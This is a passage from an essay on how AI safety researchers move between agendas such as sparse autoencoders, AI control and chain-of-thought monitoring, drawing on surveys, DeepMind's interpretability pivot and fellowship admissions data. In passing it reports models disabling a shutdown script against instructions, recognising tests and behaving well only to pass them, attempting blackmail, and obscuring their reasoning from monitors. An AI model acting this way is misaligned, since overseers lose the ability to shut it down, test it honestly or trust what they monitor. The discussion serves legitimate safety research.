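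Marks is right that the probing experiment alone cannot distinguish a bad autoencoder from a task that doesn't suit sparse classifiers, and Smith and colleagues say much the same in their list of possible explanations. His objection is weaker against the decision, which rested on failures across several tasks. Some of those failures, though, may count against more than autoencoders. Marks pointed out that when a plain classifier beats them, the task may not have needed interpretation.

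Given the choice Lakatos described, the DeepMind team mainly blamed the tool, while Marks thought interpretability as a whole deserved some of the blame. Neither suggested that a scored comparison on a language model was the wrong way to settle the matter, but they had no particular reason to, since the comparison had run smoothly and given a clear result. Their silence is therefore weak evidence of lock-in.

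### Control grew from one organisation to at least five

Work on control and work on sparse autoencoders started at almost the same time, though the story of quick turnover usually puts control later. The 2023 edition of the survey lists control evaluations at Redwood Research, a non-profit, with the charitable funder Open Philanthropy as the source of funding. It gives the staffing as ten full-time equivalents (FTEs), with a question mark. The 2024 edition lists nine FTEs, still only at Redwood, and about $6.4 million in publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024. On these figures, staffing did not grow in the agenda's first year.

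Yet the 2024 edition notes a turn "towards control instead of alignment" that had begun the year before and seemed to be continuing. This may be partly because the edition uses "control" more broadly than Redwood does. Its "Control the thing" heading includes the ordinary training of chatbots on human feedback, with more than 1,000 FTEs. A reader who took the remark to be about Redwood's agenda would overestimate how many people had joined it.

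The spread of control research to new employers is better evidence of its rise than any of the headcounts. The agenda belonged to a single non-profit in 2024, but by the end of 2025 it had reached a government institute and three of the largest AI companies. In its 2025 edition, Arb Research names five organisations: Redwood, the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has a team called Control, and DeepMind has one called Loss of Control, which also works on tests of alignment.

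The founders of the control agenda stayed with it for at least two years while others joined them. The three researchers named in the 2023 entry, Buck Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt and Kshitij Sachan, appear again in the control entries for 2024 and 2025.

### Chain-of-thought monitoring came back

Chain-of-thought monitoring dates back to at least 2023, though it is usually described as the newest of the three agendas. The 2023 survey listed an Anthropic agenda called externalised reasoning oversight, which aimed to make a language model think out loud and to use its reasoning for supervision. The entry has a question mark instead of a headcount. The 2024 edition lists the agenda among those with no public outputs that year. A related proposal for keeping written reasoning honest has an estimated headcount of one FTE.

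In September 2024 OpenAI released the first of its o1 models, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and other companies soon followed. Such models produce a lot of written reasoning in normal use, so there was much more to monitor. In 2025, Arb Research listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as funders of chain-of-thought monitoring. Most of the agenda's growth probably has little to do with disappointment over sparse autoencoders, because researchers would have had a reason to study the new models' reasoning even if DeepMind's experiment had succeeded.

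The plan behind the agenda also changed. In 2023 it included penalising a model during training for reasoning that looked dangerous, or discarding models that reasoned that way. By 2024 the related proposal was almost the reverse, to leave the reasoning alone so that it would stay informative. Someone who worked on the problem throughout would have had to rethink a central part of the approach without changing agenda, and a count of people moving between agendas would not show that change.

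In July 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several AI companies and research organisations published a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, whose subtitle calls the technique a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. They urged developers to study how well a model's written reasoning can be monitored and to consider how training decisions affect this. The technique was not entirely new, given the 2023 entry. OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in September 2026, which supports the description of it as fragile.

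If reasoning traces continue to become less useful for monitoring, researchers may leave the agenda fairly soon. That quick turnover would be little evidence that they are free to change agendas, because they would be leaving when there was less to study.

### What the counts can and cannot show

The survey's three editions are the closest we have to figures for the field over time. The table gives their FTE estimates and the number of papers and posts that the 2025 edition lists for each agenda.

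| Agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Outputs listed in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse autoencoders | no separate entry | 10–50 | 50–100 | 44 |
| Control | 10? | 9 | 5–50 | 22 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | ? | 1 | 10–100 | 17 |

The first row shows that the number of people working on sparse autoencoders rose or stayed the same in 2025, whereas it should have fallen if many had left. The 2024 range ends at 50, where the 2025 range begins, so the number could have stayed at 50 or grown from 10 to 100. For control, the figures allow anything from a loss of almost half to growth of more than fivefold. The figures for chain-of-thought monitoring grew at least tenfold, but the 2024 figure covers one specific proposal and the 2025 figure covers a whole agenda, so the two aren't comparable.

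Even within 2025, the size ranking of the three agendas is uncertain. Control and chain-of-thought monitoring together had between 15 and 150 FTEs, which could be more or fewer than sparse autoencoders had. The list of outputs is somewhat clearer, with 44 for sparse autoencoders and 39 for the other two combined. At least one of those 39, a stress test of whether models can obscure their reasoning, is listed under both control and chain-of-thought monitoring.

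But the number of outputs is a poor guide to an agenda's standing. The 44 include *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, whose findings DeepMind's team cites as support for its own negative results, and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Researchers who lose confidence in a tool write papers saying so, and these keep the count high for a while. The 2025 edition covers the year from 30 November 2024, so the count also includes about four months of work from before DeepMind announced its decision. Papers take months to finish, so some that came out after the announcement must have been started before it.

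The compilers say their estimates are rough. They spent about one hour on each entry in 2024 and two in 2025, and they are not specialists in most of the agendas. The estimates use only public information, so they miss work that companies don't publish, which may be a large omission for monitoring and control. For the 2025 edition, the compilers gathered more than 3,000 links from preprint servers, forums, researchers' own lists and social media. A language model filtered and sorted the links, and people then reviewed the results by hand. Ten friends read the draft, and the compilers asked 50 safety researchers to check the parts they knew.

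One reader reported that the entry on his own organisation's agenda gave invented titles for three outputs, although the links led to real work, and listed a criticism that did not exist. The titles have since been corrected. The number of outputs had been correct, but the reader could not tell how many other entries had the same fault.

Comparing one year with another is riskier than comparing agendas within a year, because the survey's compilers redraw their categories and search harder for each edition. The survey had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, while Arb Research estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year. If the number of links had grown at that rate from 2024, there would have been about 360 in 2025. The other 440 would then come from a more thorough search or from researchers publishing more. An agenda's listed outputs could therefore double in a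 year without the agenda gaining any researchers.

### Following the people

These totals don't measure turnover directly. An agenda with 70 people in both years may have kept all 70, or lost 40 and gained 40 others. Telling these cases apart requires tracking individuals, which the survey makes roughly possible because most entries list some of the people involved.

The 2024 entry on sparse autoencoders lists ten researchers, and only one of them, Leo Gao, is among the nine in the 2025 entry. The lists are only samples, so the small overlap doesn't mean that nearly all the researchers changed in a year. Neel Nanda, Eric Michaud and Aaron Mueller were listed in 2024 but not in 2025, yet each co-authored at least one of the 44 outputs in the 2025 entry.

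At least six of the other nine appear in 2025 under neighbouring headings within interpretability. Lee Sharkey, David Bau and Mueller are listed under reverse engineering, Senthooran Rajamanoharan under extracting a model's hidden knowledge, and Nanda and Marks under detecting lies. Some of them had worked on those subjects before, so the listings don't prove that they moved. None of the nine is named under control or chain-of-thought monitoring, whereas Gao is listed under both sparse autoencoders and chain-of-thought monitoring. In the comments on DeepMind's post, one participant wrote that he had become less hopeful about interpretability in general and now did little mechanistic interpretability, having turned to other work on models' internals and to evaluations.

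Most of the visible movement is therefore between closely related topics. An interpretability researcher who loses faith in sparse autoencoders tends to take up another problem in interpretability. DeepMind's team described a similar path. This pattern suggests that even moves between experimental agendas may be harder or less attractive than proponents of the hopeful argument assume.

The scale of DeepMind's decision is also easy to overestimate, since its announcement has only eight authors. If all eight had worked full time on sparse autoencoders and stopped completely, the loss would have been between 8% and 16% of the 2025 estimate for the agenda, and eight newcomers elsewhere would have made up for it. In the same month, March 2025, another of the best-known interpretability teams drew a different conclusion. Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which uses a close relative of the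 sparse autoencoder to follow a model's computation from one step to the next.

A prominent team can still influence researchers outside it. DeepMind had supplied many of them with autoencoders through Gemma Scope, and its doubts may have put off students choosing a first project. If so, the effect would appear mainly among newcomers and after a delay, most visibly in 2026, for which there is no comparable count yet. The last two editions of the survey came out in December, and the next may too, although its compilers have talked about replacing the annual review with a continuously updated one.

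The evidence for turnover is better over longer periods. One of the compilers wrote in the 2023 edition that the live agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field. Five years is long enough for one cohort of researchers to replace another, so a field's agendas can change completely even if few researchers ever switch agendas.

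## Which methods and tools stay the same when the agenda changes?

When Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind changed direction, it described both what it was keeping and what it was dropping. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), eight team members announced that they had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. They now wanted to work on whatever would most help artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) go well. Nanda's own hopes had already shifted by July 2025, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast. Wiblin summed this up as a shift from a low chance of an enormous benefit to a high chance of a medium-sized one.

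The team said that ambitious work, both its own and others', had made disappointing progress. Newer models had begun to show behaviour that researchers could previously only speculate about, such as recognising when they were being tested. Most interpretability techniques worked poorly on the large models and long written reasoning in which this behaviour appeared.

But the team also wrote that the "skills, tools and tastes" of interpretability researchers transfer well to other safety problems. These included experience of working with activations, practice at investigating one odd behaviour in depth, and the habit of testing several explanations against one another. The team did not much care whether the resulting work was still called mechanistic interpretability. This supports the objector, because it clearly describes a change of agenda without a change of method, although people who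 have spent years acquiring skills have some reason to think those skills are widely useful.

### Proxy tasks and simple methods

The team's new way of working starts from a goal that nobody can test yet, which it calls a North Star. One such goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they are being tested. Researchers then choose a proxy task, which they can measure on a current model and use to track progress towards the goal. For that goal, they could take a current model that behaves better when it recognises a test and try to remove the difference. A proxy task is good if success on it would make the researchers believe they were closer to the North Star. The team warns that people can optimise a proxy too hard. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and miss any model that lies more carefully.

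The team thinks it would have made faster progress in 2024 with proxy tasks. It had judged sparse autoencoders by how closely they reproduced a model's activations for a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a lower error would make possible. The team felt it had learned little in the first six months about whether autoencoders could make any activation readable. It learned far more from practical tests such as detecting harmful intent.

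The team also recommends "method minimalism", which means trying the cheapest techniques first and building something complicated only when they fail. It followed this advice when Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist being shut down. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would be switched off before it had finished. It could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes it did, even when the instructions explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and saw that it was confused by two instructions it could not both obey. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over the maths, it complied every time. (Another group, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this clarification.)

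The researchers solved an interpretability problem by reading Gemini's reasoning, which is also the basis of chain-of-thought monitoring, and never looked at the model's activations. This supports the team's claims about its habits of mind more than its claims about its tools, and the team concedes that other safety researchers have the same habits.

### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour, and according to Google DeepMind, the measured rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at noticing that it was in a test, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass.

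Researchers led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tried to remove this awareness with a **steering vector**, a direction in the model's activations that they could add or subtract while it ran. In the simplest version, they give the model two prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the situation is a test or real, and record the activations *a*(test) and *a*(real). The steering vector is the difference, *v* = *a*(test) − *a*(real). When the model later processes another prompt, they replace its activations *h* with *h* − *αv*, where *α* sets the strength of the change. If *v* represents being in a test, the model should behave as if the situation were real. When they subtracted the vector, the measured rate of misalignment rose to roughly 8%.

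That figure comes from particular tests and is not a general rate of bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model's safety document, has separate sections on the effects in "honeypot" scenarios, which tempt a model to misbehave, and in longer simulated audits. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that misaligned behaviour increased only in some cases, and that even the steered model was at least as aligned as earlier Claude models.

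The vector might also have carried some content related to misalignment, so subtracting it could have caused bad behaviour that the model would never have shown in real use. The DeepMind team doubts this but says researchers need to check for it. The team also mentions that several other steering vectors suppressed the model's statements that it was in a test without making it attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours under study. So the model's statements about being tested don't fully show what drives its behaviour.

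Sparse autoencoders did no better than the vector from a single pair of prompts. The team admits that a year earlier it would have expected autoencoders to make steering against such an abstract concept easier. But they were useful elsewhere in the investigation. Hua notes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that autoencoder features related to testing became active more often as Anthropic trained the model, and that the researchers steered with both these features and pairs of prompts. This fits Nanda's view in his December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He finds autoencoders good at suggesting explanations that nobody expected, but worse than simple tools once researchers know which concept they are looking for.

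Switching from autoencoder features to a steering vector took very little effort. The model, the access to its activations and the test scenarios stayed the same, and the steering vector required only two prompts.

### What carries over between the agendas

Changing agenda usually involves more than changing one tool. The table compares typical work in each.

| | Sparse autoencoders | AI control | Chain-of-thought monitoring |
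| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object of study | A model's activations | A model together with its safeguards | A model's written reasoning |
| Typical experiment | Train an autoencoder and try its features on a task | Have a model attempt sabotage against the safeguards | Have a monitor read the reasoning, or alter the reasoning and see what changes |
| Standard of success | Accurate and readable features; lately, better results than simple tools | Little sabotage gets through and much useful work gets done | The monitor catches misbehaviour, and the text reflects how the model reached its answer |
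| Software | Libraries that read and edit activations | Frameworks that run and score AI agents | Often only the model's text output |
| Main use of computing power | Collecting activations and training autoencoders | Running agents many times | Generating and reading many chains of thought |
| Publication | Preprints, forum posts, trained autoencoders | Preprints, forum posts, test environments | Preprints, position papers, company safety reports |

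Researchers in all three agendas rely on experiments with trained language models. They also publish quickly and in similar places, so someone who changes agenda keeps much of her audience. Companies sometimes combine the agendas in one document. In the Sonnet 4.5 system card, for example, a test of the model's capacity for sabotage comes just before the interpretability chapter.

The standards of success differ more than the shared method might suggest. In a companion piece on research areas, Google DeepMind explains that control researchers can test a set of safeguards by measuring how well a model subverts them, without a theory of how the model works inside. An interpretability technique depends on facts about the model's internals that are harder to ignore. If researchers add such a technique to a complicated control protocol, they have no robust way to measure how much it helps the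 whole protocol.

For this reason the team thinks interpretability researchers have only a limited advantage in control, though it sees some jobs for them. A linear probe needs very little extra compute because it reuses calculations the main model has already done, so it could screen every action and leave the doubtful ones to a check that needs more resources. Interpretability researchers could also investigate actions that a monitor has flagged, or detect a model that is deliberately performing badly.

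Even fewer of their tools carry over to chain-of-thought research. Most were designed for a single forward pass, in which a model processes the text so far and produces the next token, usually a word or part of a word. The team estimates that a model with 50 layers can perform about 100 sequential steps of computation in one pass, but about 100,000 while writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning, because each token feeds into the next.

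Suppose a model spends 50 sentences on a wrong approach to a maths problem, writes "Wait", finds its mistake, spends 40 sentences on a better approach and reaches the answer. It checks its work, repeats the answer and gives it to the user. An interpretability researcher could study the forward pass that produced the final answer, but the model probably just copied that answer from its reasoning. The hard part might have been finding the mistake, choosing the new approach or carrying it out. Standard tools treat the earlier text as fixed, so they can't show how the model came to write it. If the researcher edits a sentence and lets the model continue, the rest of the reasoning may change completely.

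Nanda's team has supervised work on new tools for this problem. With one, researchers have the model continue writing 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it. If, in a hypothetical test, the model got the right answer 40 times from before the sentence and 70 times from after it, the sentence would have raised the chance of success by 30 percentage points. An interpretability researcher could learn this technique in days, but it replaces many of the techniques she already uses.

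Researchers who move between experimental agendas can therefore carry over their general skills and the basic form of their experiments more easily than their particular tools. Prompts, probes and steering vectors are flexible, but many of the tools for tracing a computation through a single pass are fairly rigid.

### Shared software

The best-known software falls into two groups, tools for studying a model's internals and tools for testing its behaviour. In the first group, TransformerLens, which Nanda created, lets researchers load an open language model and read or change its activations at each layer. The library nnsight, from David Bau's group at Northeastern University, does a similar job for a wider range of networks. SAELens is used to train and analyse sparse autoencoders, and Neuronpedia is a website where people can look up a feature and see which texts activate it. In the second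 group, Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, runs a model through a set of tasks, including some that require it to act as an agent, and scores the results. ControlArena, a collection of settings for control experiments, uses Inspect.

A researcher who moves from autoencoders to control may leave her specialist library behind. TransformerLens is no use with a model she can reach only through a company's interface, but Inspect can test such a model. She keeps more general tools and resources, such as Python, the software for running neural networks, open models and access to graphics processors. Download figures would be weak evidence of how much the agendas share, because they don't show which agenda a download was for. Counting the control papers that use interpretability libraries would be more informative.

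Tools can also outlast the enthusiasm that produced them. Three weeks after the team's December post, DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, a successor to the set of autoencoders it had released in 2024. Anthropic has used autoencoders for a kind of monitoring that relies on features instead of the text a chain-of-thought monitor would use. *Section 4b*, an online summary of Anthropic's assessment of its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated system that periodically sampled transcripts from the model's training. The system looked for unusually strong activity, at the 99th percentile, in features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking (scoring well by cheating) and distress. It then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered them for worrying behaviour.

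Researchers can use general-purpose tools without committing to one theory. Those who hope to understand a network completely use the same libraries as those who have given up on that goal. But these libraries all need a trained network to work on, so someone proving a theorem about an idealised agent would gain little from the field's investment in them.

### Researchers who crossed between agendas

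Nanda has worked on or publicly discussed all three agendas. His team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and he later supervised work on resampling chains of thought. In *White-box Methods for AI Control*, a recorded conversation with Joshua Clymer, he discussed how techniques that use a model's internals could help with control. He advised starting with "the stupidest baselines you can" and said that simply prompting the model had solved the last two problems his team had tried.

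Fabien Roger co-authored the 2023 paper that introduced AI control, and in the same year he and Ryan Greenblatt studied how to prevent language models from hiding information in their written reasoning. In 2025 he co-authored *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, in which one group trained a model to have a secret goal and others, who did not know the goal, tried to find it. Autoencoders helped them do so. The DeepMind team liked this as a proxy task but noted that investigators could search the training data and find some obviously suspicious documents.

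The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists that study under pragmatic interpretability, to which it assigns 30 to 60 FTEs in 2025. The names listed there include Lee Sharkey, Nanda and Sam Marks, all of whom the 2024 survey had listed under sparse autoencoders. The list also includes the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so a name on it doesn't mean the person had joined a team.

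The careers of Nanda and Roger show that one person can work across these agendas, but both are well-known researchers with unusually broad records, so their careers do not show how common this is. Neither took up theorem proving, but neither seems to have wanted to, so this is not evidence that they couldn't have.

### Was the pivot a change of method?

One could argue that the DeepMind team did change its method, because it changed how it checks its results. It now looks for success on a task rather than a low reconstruction error. It also no longer thinks that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability had meant using a model's internals to understand it. The team now also accepts work that does only one of the two, such as using internals to steer a model without understanding it, or explaining a model without using its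 internals. In their recorded conversation, Clymer told Nanda that the field had once hoped to understand models fully, and that people now seemed to ask only whether a technique worked.

These are substantial changes, and they fit Laudan's view that scientists revise their aims, methods and theories at different times. Whether the method stayed fixed depends on how broadly it is defined. The objector is wrong about one of the most prominent cases unless "method" covers all experiments on trained networks. The objector has a reason to define it that broadly, because the worry was about work that such experiments cannot assess. The pivot brought the team no closer to that work and, if anything, moved it further away, since a result now has to pass a practical test as well.

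The team recognises how much depends on the method. It answers the objection that AGI may be very different from present language models by saying that anyone who thinks so should be less excited about "basically all empirical safety work". It expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble today's models if they arrive soon, and it considers studying the current frontier a fairly robust strategy even if they don't.

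Within days of the post, Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defended the goal DeepMind had dropped. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion, compares pragmatic techniques to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can show at once that several assumptions were wrong. He also expects that knowing why a safety technique works will remain useful when models change, or will at least give some warning before the technique fails.

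Gao's evidence is that explanations have become much simpler. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit, the part of a network responsible for it, of more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. That circuit had over 1,500 channels in total, and it left out the network's other components. Gao and his colleagues have since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They check a circuit by replacing the activity of everything outside it with average values and testing whether the model still shows the behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the newer work, because Gao and his colleagues trained new models to be easy to interpret, whereas the 2022 researchers used an existing one. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that the approach will extend to existing models.

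One commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that a partial explanation can't rule out hidden structure that would overturn it. Networks also tend to compensate when a researcher disables one part, which may make that part look unimportant. The commenter asked why the programme should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic if Gao would settle for incomplete but sturdy explanations.

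*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a third position and proposes training an AI assistant to do the interpreting. In its example, one network compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a second must answer questions about the model's behaviour using only that list. The proposal borrows the sparse features of autoencoders but uses them because people can inspect them.

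These critics disagree with DeepMind about aims and measures, but they all propose experiments on trained networks. Gao claims that the ambitious programme has good empirical feedback because researchers can measure how faithful a circuit is. He says every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest measures, which leaves plenty of room to improve.

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) comes closer to questioning the demand for practical results. Bau tells how Venice's glassmakers were selling spectacles around 1600, when Galileo ground Venetian glass into lenses for a telescope. The city's senators valued the telescope for spotting distant ships. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks interpretability researchers should likewise ask what thinking is, even if the answer has no immediate use. When a reader objected that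 Galileo had been pursuing one of the great questions of his time, not just acting out of curiosity, Bau agreed and revised the text. In the story, the same craft served both a trade and a revolution in astronomy, which suggests that shared tools need not produce shared conclusions. But Bau still proposes an experiment, in which researchers take a trained model apart and inspect its calculations.

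The most sweeping criticism came from a commenter whom others address as Richard. He divides safety work into attempts to influence politics, engineering and science, and would like more science, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He considers nearly everything on a list that included control and chain-of-thought monitoring to be engineering, at least as people now pursue it. Only agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability, roughly, seem robustly good to him. Since the first relies on proofs and the second on experiments, his preference does not depend on that difference in method. A defender of the engineering agendas answered that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from modest steps, and that any of these agendas could make the difference between catastrophe and safety. He added that "engineering", in Richard's sense, covers much of what most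 people call science.

### Work that takes longer than two weeks

The DeepMind team lets a researcher explore freely for a fixed period, after which she must look for a proxy task that confirms her findings. Internally, the team aims to take no more than two weeks to get a good indication of whether a direction is working. A researcher who has found no proxy task by then may extend the period, but the team recommends doing so only once.

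A rough calculation shows how strongly such a rule can favour quick work. Suppose a project's first measurable result is equally likely to arrive at any moment, with an average wait of *T* weeks. The chance of a result within *t* weeks is then 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*). A project with an average wait of two weeks has a 63% chance of a result by a two-week deadline and an 86% chance after a two-week extension. For a project with an average wait of 100 weeks, the chances are 2% and 4%. If there were ten such slow projects, the rule would probably end them all, even if each were worth fifty quick ones, because the chance of meeting the deadline does not depend on the value of the result.

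The team says researchers can continue past two weeks if they see signs of progress, and that slower subjects, such as the design of new architectures, need longer. It concedes that undirected science may produce the most important discoveries and thinks some of the field should pursue it. But it believes the next researcher to join is more likely to persist too long with a fruitless idea than to abandon a good one. Two weeks is also a sensible limit for many experiments on language models, because a first attempt may take only an afternoon.

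Looking for proxy tasks from the start can hurt even experimental work, though. Lindsey's team at Anthropic spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, without a clear goal. Eventually it found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character. This suggested a practical test of whether strengthening that direction would make the model harder to manipulate. The DeepMind team accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had looked for proxy tasks from the start. The Sonnet 4.5 work also began with someone wondering what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. DeepMind makes an exception for Lindsey's team, citing its excellent judgment and early access to new models, but few newcomers have either.

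Where no good proxy task exists, the team usually recommends waiting. For example, some future models may reason in lists of numbers that people cannot read, which would defeat chain-of-thought monitoring. The team considers detecting deception in such models extremely important, but is too unsure what they will look like to study the problem productively now. Waiting makes sense if the experiment will become possible in time. It makes less sense for a question in agent foundations, such as whether an agent can trust its successor to keep its goals, because better language models may never make the question testable.

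Formal work can still qualify if it produces a technique that performs well. The team says it would welcome a complex method from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how networks learn, if the method verifiably worked. A theorem that only clarified a concept or proved a design impossible would have a harder time qualifying. One commenter suggested exempting researchers who could explain both why a proxy task was hard to find for their goal and why the work was worth continuing without one. He thought this a much higher bar because it would depend on deductive arguments that are harder to get right and take more effort for others to check. The reply was that the exemption seemed reasonable but the bar was indeed high.

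## How do training, hiring and funding steer new researchers?

A newcomer to AI safety usually has to win several people's backing before she can choose her own research. A common route starts with a university reading group, followed by a technical course, a mentored fellowship and then a job. At each step, someone judges her on a few weeks' or months' work. This favors work that gives quick results, long before she joins a team with a two-week rule like DeepMind's.

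### The first courses

The syllabus of MAIA, an AI safety group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covers deception, power-seeking, AI control, interpretability and governance. Under research and careers, it lists active alignment agendas and the "empirical research workflow". Students read about many kinds of danger, but they learn to do research by experiment.

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four-to-five-week bootcamp that teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want to work on AI safety. Some alumni have gone on to the MATS fellowship, and others to engineering jobs at organisations such as the UK AI Security Institute.

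ARENA ran its seventh course in London in January and February 2026. About 370 people applied for the 30 places and took a coding test. The 29 who attended could spend the first week on neural networks and PyTorch, a standard library for building them. They then had a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations of language models, and a final week for a project. The interpretability week covered TransformerLens, linear probes and sparse autoencoders, and included talks by three members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In the evaluations week, they learned to use Inspect. The timetable had no week on proof or agent foundations.

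ARENA participants estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken them 9.4 weeks on average. They rated their confidence in interpretability at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.0 after it. These are guesses by people who had just taken the course and enjoyed it (they rated it 9.7 out of 10), but they suggest that ARENA more than halves the time needed to start experimental work. If agent foundations takes years of technical study, as Wentworth thinks the core problems do, good teaching helps people start experimental work sooner but does little to shorten the preparation for formal work.

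ARENA changes its topics quickly. Its staff say that techniques in the field can become obsolete within months. Soon after the January course, they completed their largest expansion of the material so far, adding exercises on linear probes, interpreting models that reason in writing, and emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave much more widely. They also planned new material on AI control for the next course. By August, according to Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026), the curriculum had five chapters, with control among the evaluation exercises. Interpretability was still the largest chapter, with 12 exercise sets.

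The people who revised the ARENA course easily changed what newcomers learn, but every topic they added concerns trained networks. The objector would expect this, but so would anyone who took ARENA to be a school for engineers, as it has always claimed to be.

### How MATS divides its places

MATS has room for both methods. It matches new researchers with experienced mentors for 10 to 12 weeks. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, that summer's cohort was to be the program's largest, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. A year earlier, MATS (2025) had 98 scholars and 57 mentors.

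In the winter of 2023–24, 52% of the presentations at MATS featured interpretability. For its winter 2025 cohort, MATS reduced interpretability's share in favour of evaluations, oversight and control. Some of the field's turnover therefore happens through the choice of mentors for newcomers, without established researchers having to change agendas.

Applicants to MATS now choose among broad tracks, and the empirical track closely matches what the objector calls a method. MATS defines this track "by its methods rather than any single research agenda". Its fellows train, probe and measure real models, and their projects include interpretability, control and red-teaming. It is the largest track and the most common way into technical safety research.

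The theory track of MATS is for problems that experiments on today's models may never settle. Fellows rely mainly on reasoning and proof, on subjects such as agent foundations and formal models of trust. The track also extends beyond formal approaches to include work on the moral status of AI systems, and fellows in some streams (groups led by particular mentors) run experiments too.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of the summer 2026 intake, gives figures for each track. Mentors ranked the applicants they wanted, and the programme then made offers to some and put the rest on a waiting list.

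| Track selected | Applied | Ranked by a mentor | Offered a place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empirical | 1,683 | 147 | 107 |
| Theory | 687 | 75 | 36 |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 30 | 17 |
| Technical governance | 373 | 25 | 20 |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 14 | 6 |
| All applicants | 2,203 | 189 | 126 |

The track counts add up to more than the totals because applicants could select several tracks. Of the 126 people with offers, 107 had selected empirical work and 19 had not. So at least 17 of the 36 who had selected theory had also selected empirical work, and some of them may have ended up running experiments.

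One test for lock-in is to compare what newcomers want to do with what they end up doing. These figures allow only part of that comparison. About 31% of applicants selected theory, as did about 29% of those with offers, so MATS does not seem to have turned away people with theoretical interests at an unusual rate. But applicants could easily tick an extra box, so a tick may not show strong interest. They had also presumably read about the job market beforehand, which may have influenced their choices. The analysis also doesn't include the number of places in each track.

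Of the 75 theory applicants whom mentors ranked, 39 (52%) got no offer, compared with 40 of the 147 ranked empirical applicants (27%). A simple explanation is that theory mentors found more good candidates than they had room for. If so, a shortage of places may hold back formal work more than a shortage of interest, and paying for more theory mentors would have an effect within a cohort or two. But mentors may instead have ranked these applicants lower. Many people are in both groups, so one year's figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

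### What the scores reward

Before mentors saw the applicants, MATS gave those on the empirical track a score:

score = 0.50 × research skill + 0.35 × technical skill + 0.15 × soft skills.

Machine-learning engineering made up half of the technical skill score, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. Mathematics therefore counted for 7% of the total score and engineering for 28%. MATS also multiplied the research skill score by 1 if the applicant's experience directly matched their preferred streams, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.6 if it was distant.

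A hypothetical mathematician who scores 9 out of 10 for research in a distant field, 10 for mathematics, 3 for each kind of engineering and 7 for soft skills would get a total of 5.3. An engineer with directly relevant experience who scores 6 for research, 5 for mathematics, 8 for each kind of engineering and 7 for soft skills would get 6.6. If MATS counted the mathematician's research in full, she would get 7.1 and rank above the engineer.

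A formula like this makes it harder to move from one method to another, because it discounts the experience that someone from outside would bring, although engineering skill is a reasonable requirement for a track of engineering-heavy experiments. A wider review of several cohorts, MATS (2026), casts some doubt on another of the programme's filters, a standard coding test called CodeSignal. Applicants' scores predicted who got in, but had almost no correlation with how mentors later rated the fellows. The review recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it. However, mentors rate only the people who got in, most of whom presumably did well on the test, and a correlation is hard to detect among people with similar scores.

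The experimental agendas may not all draw on similarly trained people. In the same review, interpretability mentors gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skill, whereas mentors in control and oversight preferred software engineering and soft skills. A fellow who suited one group of mentors might have been a mediocre candidate for the other.

### Wentworth's selection model

A field could drift towards easy problems even if nobody wanted it to. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth explains this with two imaginary graduates, Alice and Bob, who both enter a programme such as MATS or get a short grant.

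1. Alice chooses eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when its reports and sensors could mislead us. Bob chooses debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides so that a person can judge who is right.
2. After a few months Alice understands much better why her problem is hard. She also sees, correctly, that she is getting nowhere.
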